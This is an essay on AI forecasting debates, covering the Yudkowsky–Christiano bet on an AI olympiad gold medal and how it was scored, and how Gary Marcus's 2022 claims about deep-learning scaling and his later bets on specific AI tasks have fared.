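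Yudkowsky replied that being unsurprised in retrospect didn't count for much either, and that Dario Amodei deserved credit for GPT-2 and GPT-3 because he had predicted them. He said Christiano could start building a record without an opponent by publishing any bold predictions he could make about the next five years. Christiano objected that he had no idea how to judge a forecaster in isolation. He argued that people who disagree about how often strange things happen need to assign probabilities to the same events.

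Christiano wrote that over the next ten years he expected developers to train powerful systems mostly to imitate human behaviour over short stretches, and then adjust them with much smaller amounts of feedback on longer tasks. This describes ChatGPT well, and he wrote it a year before ChatGPT appeared. He was partly forecasting his own field, since he had helped to develop training from human feedback at OpenAI. The prediction fits the latest models less well because they also practise extensively on problems with checkable answers. He contrasted the approach he expected with theorem proving working well, which turned out to be an unlucky choice.

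The dispute resumed the following spring, when Jotto999 (2022), in *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records*, compared Yudkowsky to a financial pundit who keeps warning of a recession, says nobody can know when it will come, and takes credit for every fall in the market. Jotto999 wanted forecasters to make clear predictions in advance, give probabilities, and make enough forecasts to rule out luck. Hardly anyone credited with foreseeing GPT-3 has made that many forecasts.

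In the replies, Christiano said that the industry, with its huge computing contracts and many laboratories of similar ability, looked more like Hanson's world than Yudkowsky's. Another commenter expected teams of about ten people to keep advancing the frontier, as he thought DeepMind and OpenAI had done. His claim was informal, but an outsider could check it because he had given a number. Ten months later somebody counted 290 names on OpenAI's list of contributors to GPT-4. The commenter accepted this as counterevidence and said he had already become less confident.

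### Why they found so little to bet on

Alexander's explanation is that Christiano expects steady growth, while Yudkowsky expects steady growth until everybody suddenly dies, so their forecasts match until then. Yudkowsky also spreads his probability over many possible futures. He said it would be very hard to find anything new that he thought was 75 percent likely within five years and Christiano thought was only 25 percent likely.

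Yudkowsky listed some things that seemed more likely on Christiano's view than on his own: fairly ordinary programmers earning $10 million a year, $10 trillion spent on training one model, and a four-year doubling of the world economy. Christiano didn't expect many such programmers, or a training run that expensive until after the danger from AI had reached its critical point. He was happy to bet on economic growth, but Yudkowsky could hardly win that bet before 2045 unless the world was ending. Christiano suggested milder versions, such as training runs costing $1 billion, and assumed that he considered these much more likely than Yudkowsky did.

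### The terms and the scoring

The olympiad came up because Yudkowsky was more hopeful about theorem proving. He said he would not be surprised by a run of shocking headlines in 2023, followed in 2024 by an AI meeting the IMO Grand Challenge, a public challenge to build an AI that wins gold at the olympiad. Forecasters on the website Metaculus gave about an 8 percent chance that this would happen by 2025, and their median date was 2039. Yudkowsky put the chance at 16 percent or more, at least double their figure.

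Christiano's first estimates were about 1 percent for 2024 and under 4 percent for the end of 2025. He then looked through ten years of olympiad papers and found that contestants could often win gold by solving only four of the six problems. Two of the ten papers looked possible for a very good automated prover, and four more looked tough but possible. He raised his estimate to 8 percent. He later pointed out that he had seen no new AI progress that week, so the change reflected what he had learned about olympiads.

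Christiano (2022) set out the terms that February in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. The AI had to exist before the contest and work within the contest's time limits, and it could succeed in any year from 2022 to 2025. The stake was credit as a forecaster, measured in bits. A forecaster earns one bit for assigning the actual outcome twice the probability that the rival assigned it.

- Gold: log₂(0.16 / 0.08) = 1 bit to Yudkowsky
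- No gold: log₂(0.92 / 0.84) ≈ 0.13 bits to Christiano

Christiano invited Yudkowsky to name a higher probability and so earn more if he was right. Others gave higher probabilities. One commenter on the bet said 30 percent, and an early trader on Manifold, a site where people bet with play money, moved the market's probability down from 58 percent to 40.

| Probability of gold | Given by | Gain over Christiano if gold | Loss to Christiano if not |
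|---|---|---|---|
| 16% | Yudkowsky | 1.00 bits | 0.13 bits |
| 30% | A commenter | 1.91 bits | 0.39 bits |
| 40% | Manifold, after the early trade | 2.32 bits | 0.62 bits |
| 50% | Nobody; for comparison | 2.64 bits | 0.88 bits |

If Yudkowsky had said 50 percent, he would have stood to gain more than two and a half times as much and to lose nearly seven times as much. At 16 percent, even by his own odds, his expected gain was only about a twentieth of a bit (0.16 × 1 − 0.84 × 0.13).

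Christiano also gave a probability of under 4 percent that an AI would solve the hardest problem in any of those years. He said beforehand that a gold medal would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25 to perhaps 40 percent, and of a hard takeoff from 30 to perhaps 50 percent. He said a bronze or silver medal would not change either estimate.

### The result in July 2025

On 19 July 2025, OpenAI announced that an experimental language model had solved five of the six Olympiad problems, scoring 35 points out of 42. Willison (2025), in *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, quotes the researcher Alexander Wei as saying that the model worked in two 4.5-hour sessions, without tools or the internet, and wrote its proofs in ordinary language. Two days later, Google DeepMind announced its own gold, for the same five problems. Its systems had reached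 silver standard in 2024, but Willison notes that people had first translated the problems into formal language and that some solutions took up to three days. In 2025 Google DeepMind used a single model and kept to the time limit.

Shortly before the contest, Christiano had posted detailed terms on Manifold. He wanted complete solutions, with no partial credit, from a system built before 15 July, and he would accept a company's own grading if it looked defensible. He had already waived the Grand Challenge's requirement that the AI be open source. One ambiguity remained, because Yudkowsky had originally spoken of the capability existing by the end of 2025. Christiano said he would have given that looser version a 10 percent chance. Traders had also argued over whether a new model solving the 2024 paper would count, until Christiano said on Manifold that he would judge only by the 2025 contest.

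Commenters on *OpenAI Claims IMO Gold Medal* complained that OpenAI had announced its result too early and had not worked with the organisers on testing, so they couldn't be sure that its medal was genuine. This didn't affect the outcome of the bet, because DeepMind had cooperated with the organisers and its result was enough by itself. The market stood at 45 percent before the contest and rose to 93 percent after OpenAI's announcement. It later resolved to yes, with Christiano's confirmation, and Yudkowsky won his bit.

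Christiano's side forecast about the hardest problem also came true, since both companies' models failed on problem 6. The forecast came closer to failing in 2024, when DeepMind's system solved problem 6, though not within the time limit. Christiano's rules normally treated problem 6 as the hardest, but switched to problem 3 if problem 6 was algebra and problem 3 was combinatorics. This exception applied in 2024, and the system failed on problem 3. Yudkowsky had never given a rival figure for the hardest problem, so Christiano earned no bits for this forecast.

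### What one bit is worth

Like Christiano, other forecasters underestimated AI's progress in mathematics. In 2021 the researcher Jacob Steinhardt ran a contest in which experienced forecasters at the company Hypermind predicted scores on two tests for June 2022. The blog Planned Obsolescence gives the results. On MMLU, which has multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects, they expected the best score to rise from 44 to 57 percent, and it reached 68. On MATH, a set of problems from high school competitions, they expected about 13 percent and thought anything above 20 extremely unlikely, but the best model scored 50. Steinhardt had expected an even lower score on MATH. He did much better a year later, when the results fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast for MATH and the 66th for MMLU.

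Against that background, Yudkowsky's 16 percent was a good forecast, but it may not be much evidence for his theory. One commenter on the bet thought most people working in deep learning would give an even higher probability. Christiano found this quite plausible and said it made him uneasy, because he would have liked Yudkowsky to hold the more unusual view. Someone who did not believe in sudden takeoff could have given 30 percent just from knowing how fast language models were improving, and would have scored 0.9 bits better than Yudkowsky.

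Christiano had also warned that the bet was mostly a test of his intuition about a field he had never worked in. Theorem proving had no real trend to extrapolate and had attracted little investment, so a jump there would not contradict his view of crowded, well-funded industries. He thought the most likely winner was a more traditional automated prover in a year with easy problems. Yudkowsky thought theorem proving might be held back by a missing technique. The AIs that won were language models writing ordinary proofs, and OpenAI said it had not relied on narrow methods built for the task.

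The gold medals also don't look much like a sudden jump. An OpenAI prover had solved two olympiad problems by early 2022, and DeepMind's silver came a year before the golds, so a slightly worse AI did come first. Wei placed the result in a series of tests that take the best humans about 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 minutes per problem, which makes it look like the next step in steady progress. But he chose that series after the result, and Yudkowsky had complained in 2021 that somebody can always find a steady trend afterwards. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that we learned little from the result even about AI's mathematical ability, because the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI could already solve, and the sixth was far harder. Given this evidence, Christiano's promised shift in his probability of a hard takeoff, from 30 to 50 percent, looks too large.

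The question about world output is still undecided. Christiano's prediction holds if output doubles over four years, which takes growth of 19 percent a year, before it first doubles in a single year. Metaculus forecasters gave this a 69 percent chance, about four points lower than before the 2021 exchange. Yudkowsky expects the growth figures to look ordinary until it is too late to collect on a bet. Ordinary growth so far doesn't settle the question, because Christiano said in 2021 that an olympiad gold could come well before any massive economic impact.

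## Gary Marcus and the claim that scaling would reach its limits

Yudkowsky, Hanson and Christiano all expected AI to become enormously powerful, but disagreed about how that would happen. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, doubted that deep learning, the most popular method, could make AI that powerful. In March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT, he published *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* in the magazine Nautilus. He has since said several times that events have proved it right, while some of the best-known people in the industry have made fun of it. People still argue about the essay because it makes several claims, some of which have held up much better than others.

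### The essay of March 2022

Marcus's main target was the scaling laws that Kaplan and colleagues had published in 2020. He objected that the laws measure how well a model predicts words, which is a poor substitute for "genuine comprehension". He also pointed out that the laws were observations and might stop holding, as Moore's law for computer chips arguably had. He wrote that deep learning might already be running into its limits, "perhaps already approaching a point of diminishing returns". As evidence, he cited research by DeepMind and others on models larger than GPT-3, which found that scaling had begun to falter on truthfulness, reasoning and common sense.

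Marcus tested GPT-3 with the computer scientist Ernest Davis. In one of their prompts, a thirsty person with a bad cold absentmindedly pours a teaspoon of grape juice into a glass of cranberry juice. The drink looks fine, and the person can't smell anything. GPT-3 continued the story with "drink it. You are now dead."

Marcus's remedy was to bring back symbols, codes that stand for things and can be manipulated by general rules, like x and y in algebra. He wanted neurosymbolic systems, which combine such rules with neural networks. As evidence, he described a 2021 contest to write a program that plays NetHack, a dungeon game from 1987. A purely symbolic program beat the best neural networks by 3 to 1. Marcus suspected that the networks struggled because the game builds a new dungeon every time, so memorising old ones doesn't help. But the result is weak evidence about larger language models,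 because the contestants were programs for playing one game.

About a month later Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote "Give me the confidence of a mediocre deep learning skeptic". Marcus (2025) quotes this line and similar jokes in *The most underreported and important story in AI right now*. Altman's colleague Greg Brockman mocked the title, which was easy to mock because it is much bolder than the text.

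### Four claims in one essay

People who argue about the essay are often arguing about different predictions:

- progress would soon stall;
- size alone would not make models reliable;
- size alone would not produce AGI;
- hybrids of neural networks and symbols would win.

The title suggests a stall, and that prediction failed quickly. OpenAI showed GPT-4 to Bill Gates in August 2022, five months after the essay, and released it the following March. In *Five ways in which the last 3 months*, Marcus calls GPT-4 "one more huge advance" and says that in 2022 he was agnostic about how many more leaps there would be. His "may" and "perhaps" are consistent with that, but they are also consistent with almost any other outcome, so he can't claim much credit for the sentence now that something like it has happened.

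Returns did slow eventually. In November 2024 Ilya Sutskever, an early believer in scale, told Reuters that the gains from scaling up pretraining had levelled off. Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict huge amounts of text. The Information, a trade publication, reported that OpenAI's next model, Orion, improved on GPT-4 by far less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Marcus had written in April 2024 that language models had reached diminishing returns. That was a better forecast than his 2022 one, because he made it seven months before these reports and didn't hedge it.

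"Diminishing returns" is ambiguous, though. The scaling laws had always implied them in the ordinary sense, but in 2024 the improvements people notice seemed to have started shrinking too. Marcus was also not alone in thinking that the laws might fail. Kaplan and colleagues had themselves calculated roughly where they must break down.

Marcus's claim about reliability has the best record of the four. In February 2025, he tried Grok 3, which Elon Musk's AI company had trained with 15 times the compute of its predecessor. Its output described an earthquake in Billings, Montana, that had never happened. The mathematician Daniel Litt found many invented facts in the output of Deep Research, an OpenAI tool that searches the web and writes reports. The mathematical proofs that AI produced in 2026 also fit this claim in one respect, since the models still make mistakes and people trust the largest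 proofs because a separate program has checked every step.

Some researchers disagreed with Marcus's claim about AGI. In May 2022 Nando de Freitas, then at DeepMind, wrote "It's all about scale now! The Game is Over!" Developers have since added much besides scale, so Marcus was right that they would need to. But he set no date, and developers no longer rely on scale alone, so nobody is running the experiment that could prove him wrong.

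### Bigger models and old mistakes

Marcus's examples have held up less well than his general claims. In *My Bet*, Alexander (2022) tried a newer version of GPT-3 on prompts that earlier models had failed. It got between five and seven of the nine GPT-2 failures right, depending on how strictly one marks. Alexander gave it four and a half out of six on prompts that the original GPT-3 had failed. In one of those six, about a thirsty person with grape juice in their drink, the newer model had the person take a sip to find out whether the grape juice had spoiled the taste.

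Alexander also tried a similar question in each case, to check that OpenAI had not just patched Marcus's examples. He thought some of the remaining mistakes were reasonable. For example, the model completed "I grew up in Trenton. I speak fluent" with "Spanish", and few people from New Jersey would mention that they speak English. He concluded that anyone unhappy with an AI's performance should wait a year or two. He said Marcus might still be right that the models lacked some kind of intelligence, but that none of these failures showed it.

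The test was small, and Alexander marked it himself. It also can't show that size fixed the mistakes, because Marcus referred to the newer model as InstructGPT, a version that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions, and that training may have mattered more. In a reply quoted in *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling*, Marcus conceded that GPT-3 was "genuinely better" than GPT-2 and more likely to answer any given example correctly, but he still thought the underlying problem remained. In a further reply, *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?*, he complained that Alexander had claimed he said GPT's failures "prove" statistical AI to be a dead end. The complaint was fair, because in 2020 he had called GPT-2 only a clear sign that it was time to consider other approaches.

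The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist made a more precise forecast in *larger language models may disappoint you*, which he drafted in July 2021. He predicted that bigger models would be no smarter than GPT-3. He agreed with the enthusiasts that the loss would keep falling, and that a perfect predictor of text would need most human abilities, but he doubted that an affordable drop in loss would make models noticeably more intelligent.

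His evidence was that GPT-3, with examples in its prompt, did about as well on most tasks as BERT-Large, a model 500 times smaller that researchers had trained further for each task. He thought nobody could tell whether the extra size had added very little or prompting was a bad way to find out what GPT-3 could do. A text predictor continues a text in the same vein, including its mistakes, so its output may understate its abilities. A fair test would reward the model for succeeding, like a mouse that finds food at the end of a maze.

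The forecast was wrong, as AI now proves famous theorems, but the point about the maze was perceptive. Developers now train models by rewarding correct answers, and this has brought out abilities that nobody got from GPT-3 by prompting. When nostalgebraist published the draft in November 2021, he said he no longer fully endorsed it. His forecast was much easier to refute than Marcus's because it was more specific.

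### Are reasoning models hybrids?

In late 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to work through a problem at length before answering. The Chinese company DeepSeek followed with R1. These reasoning models perform better with more computing time per question, and supporters of scaling and supporters of hybrid systems can both cite them as evidence for their view.

Marcus argues that developers turned to reasoning models because pretraining was no longer enough, and that he had said new techniques would be necessary. He also counts these models as partly neurosymbolic, because DeepSeek used explicit rules to check some of R1's answers during training. He was already using this broad definition in his 2022 essay, where he counted AlphaGo as a hybrid because it combined neural networks with an old symbolic method of searching through possible moves.

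A supporter of scaling can answer that DeepSeek's rules only grade answers during training, while the finished model is still a neural network producing text. Extra training and computing time are kinds of scale. The mathematics olympiad results also counted against Marcus, since the models that won gold wrote in ordinary prose, while DeepMind's earlier formal-language system won only silver.

Models that write and run code, or send their proofs to a checker, are better examples of what Marcus wanted. The essay distinguished having symbols from processing them by rules. Marcus thought that the lists of numbers by which networks represent words "look remarkably like symbols", so GPT-3 would already be a hybrid if having symbols were enough. Running code also involves processing symbols by rules.

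The hardest case to classify is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. De Toffoli and Duede write in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that it followed the disproof in May 2026 of a Paul Erdős conjecture that had been open for 80 years, OpenAI's proof of the Navier-Stokes problem in September, and hundreds of smaller results in October. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had produced with the company's model Claude. It was 17.4 million lines long and written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step of an argument. Aaronson (2026) took the title *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* from "stochastic parrots", a phrase for language models that Marcus had quoted approvingly in 2022, and soon had to add a note explaining that he was joking.

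Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, called the result "truly, genuinely amazing" but explained why he didn't expect similar success in other fields. An exceptional mathematician had guided the work for months. Claude had also relied on Lean, which Marcus describes as symbolic AI, and on mathlib, a library of over two million lines of formal mathematics that people had built over years. Medicine and business have no comparable library. He compared the proof to Deep Blue's 1997 chess victory, which was impressive but led to little else.

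Marcus's strongest point is about Mathlib, since his first reason for hybrids in 2022 was that an AI should not have to relearn what people have already written down in symbols. His point about Lean is weaker, because Lean mainly checked the argument, and Claude did much of the work of finding it. His point about human guidance is weaker still. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes Alpöge as saying that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that most of the 377 results in OpenAI's October release came from a single prompt.

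In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Yudkowsky, who expects the method to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", including improving AI. Marcus had predicted in 2024 that checkable methods would help mathematics more than other fields. They agree that checking is what matters, but disagree about how much of the world can be checked. Testable fields do include software, which seems a far larger field than chess.

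Claude and Lean together are a hybrid by the definition Marcus gave in advance, and he deserves credit for that. But as late as March 2024 he thought AI needed a "paradigm shift". The actual change was less dramatic, because developers kept the neural networks, trained them differently and gave them symbolic tools that people already used.

### How Marcus has scored himself

Marcus often returns to the essay, so his record is easier to follow than most. For its second anniversary he wrote a report card, *Two years later, deep learning is still faced with the same fundamental challenges*, and marked most of the essay's statements "still true". Many of these described the world in 2022 rather than predicting anything, such as the statement that no radiologist had lost a job to AI. He also wrote that driverless cars had still not been rolled out commercially, although Waymo was already selling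 driverless rides. He acknowledged "obvious and immense progress" elsewhere and said he would soften the title slightly.

The reports about Orion prompted Marcus to make a bolder claim in November 2024, when he wrote in *CONFIRMED* that the truth about scaling was finally coming out. Early the next year he was more careful, granting that the essay "didn't anticipate how well a system like Deep Research might work", but he found it "bang on" in most other respects. He also admitted that he had never predicted exactly one more giant leap, yet he called the single leap to GPT-4 "broadly consistent" with his warnings. He was fitting the warnings to the outcome after the fact, since two or three leaps would have been consistent with them too.

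By December 2025, Marcus was describing the essay more narrowly. *“Scale Is All You Need” is dead* presents it as the start of a campaign against the idea that scaling would lead all the way to AGI: "I said it would never work. It didn't." This is a fair reading, since the essay does argue that deep learning is only a small part of what AI needs. It is also the easiest reading to defend, and it leaves out the essay's suggestion that returns were diminishing in early 2022.

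*The great Generative AI unraveling* (Marcus, 2026), published on 13 November, is mostly about money. Marcus had warned since August 2023 that AI companies would all follow the same recipe, cut their prices and struggle to make a profit. Now the share prices of Nvidia and other suppliers were falling, and he thought the bubble was bursting. He admitted that high valuations had lasted "a *lot* longer than I expected". He wrote that Anthropic, which had hoped to go public at a valuation of $2 trillion, would be lucky to get $1.5 trillion. Three days later, in *Game over, man* (2026), he wondered whether the company would go public as planned.

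The company went public on 19 November. The Associated Press reported that the shares rose 17 percent on the first day, to a valuation of about $1.75 trillion, so the offer price had valued the company at almost exactly the $1.5 trillion Marcus named. Fortune reported that the shares were about 45 percent above the offer price by 4 December, which implies a valuation of nearly $2.2 trillion. Marcus predicted the price correctly but has so far been wrong about the bubble. Even a crash would not show that he was right about scaling, because investors can overpay for a technology that works.

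### The tasks for 2029 and 2027

Marcus has also named specific tasks and staked money on them, which few of his critics have done. Rob Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, said in July 2026 that the forecasts were poor but that making them was virtuous.

In 2022, after Elon Musk said that he expected AGI by 2029, Marcus proposed a bet on five tasks in *Dear Elon Musk, here are five things you might want to consider*. In 2024, he and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, agreed on a second bet with ten tasks in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*

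| | Offer to Musk, 2022 | Bet with Brundage, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Marcus loses if AI can do | 3 of 5 tasks | 8 of 10 tasks |
| Deadline | 2029 | End of 2027 |
| Stakes | $100,000, later $500,000 as others backed Marcus | $2,000 from Marcus, $20,000 from Brundage |
| Status | No reply from Musk a week later | Open |

The five tasks are to follow a film, answer questions about a novel, cook in an unfamiliar kitchen, write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description, and turn arbitrary mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check. In June 2024 Marcus added that a single system must do three of them. He called this a clarification, but it makes the bet harder for him to lose. In the letter proposing the bet, he also guaranteed that Musk would not ship cars that drive themselves everywhere in 2022 or 2023, a specific prediction that proved correct.

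Marcus listed the tasks roughly from easiest to hardest for people, with the proofs last. AI has since become extremely good at that task. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how the company's staff directed dozens of AI agents that translated the classification of finite simple groups into Lean over 24 days. The original proof fills about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles, and the Lean version has 43.1 million lines. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues report in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* that the work exposed a problem in one published argument, which they had to work around. Anthropic had already translated a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean with AI, a job that *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem* says people had expected to take years.

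For the bet with Brundage, Marcus accepted an easier version of this task. The AI must translate 20 out of 20 papers from different areas, and the papers may rely only on results that are already in formal libraries or take little extra reading to reach. These libraries are growing fast. In November 2026, Axiom's *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean* added a 7,500-page reference work on algebraic geometry. The judges have not yet ruled on the 20 papers, but Marcus seems unlikely to win on this task.

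Marcus is in a stronger position on the bet as a whole. At ten to one, Brundage should want the bet only if he thinks he has at least a 91 percent chance of winning (20,000 / 22,000). In January 2025, forecasters in Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Brundage a 17 percent chance. They also gave a 96 percent chance that AI would manage at least three of Marcus's proposed achievements before 2030, so they expected Marcus to win the bet with Brundage, which has an earlier deadline, but lose on the tasks for 2029. The money is partly symbolic, because each man has promised to donate his stake whoever wins, and the winner only chooses the charity for both.

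Three of the ten tasks are a Pulitzer-calibre book, an Oscar-calibre screenplay and a Nobel-calibre scientific discovery, each "with little or no human involvement". Brundage can miss only two tasks, so AI must manage at least one of these even if it does all the others. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis may not count as the discovery. Marcus stresses Alpöge's months of guidance and says that the proof has so far brought no new techniques, and if the judges agree with him on either point, it won't qualify.
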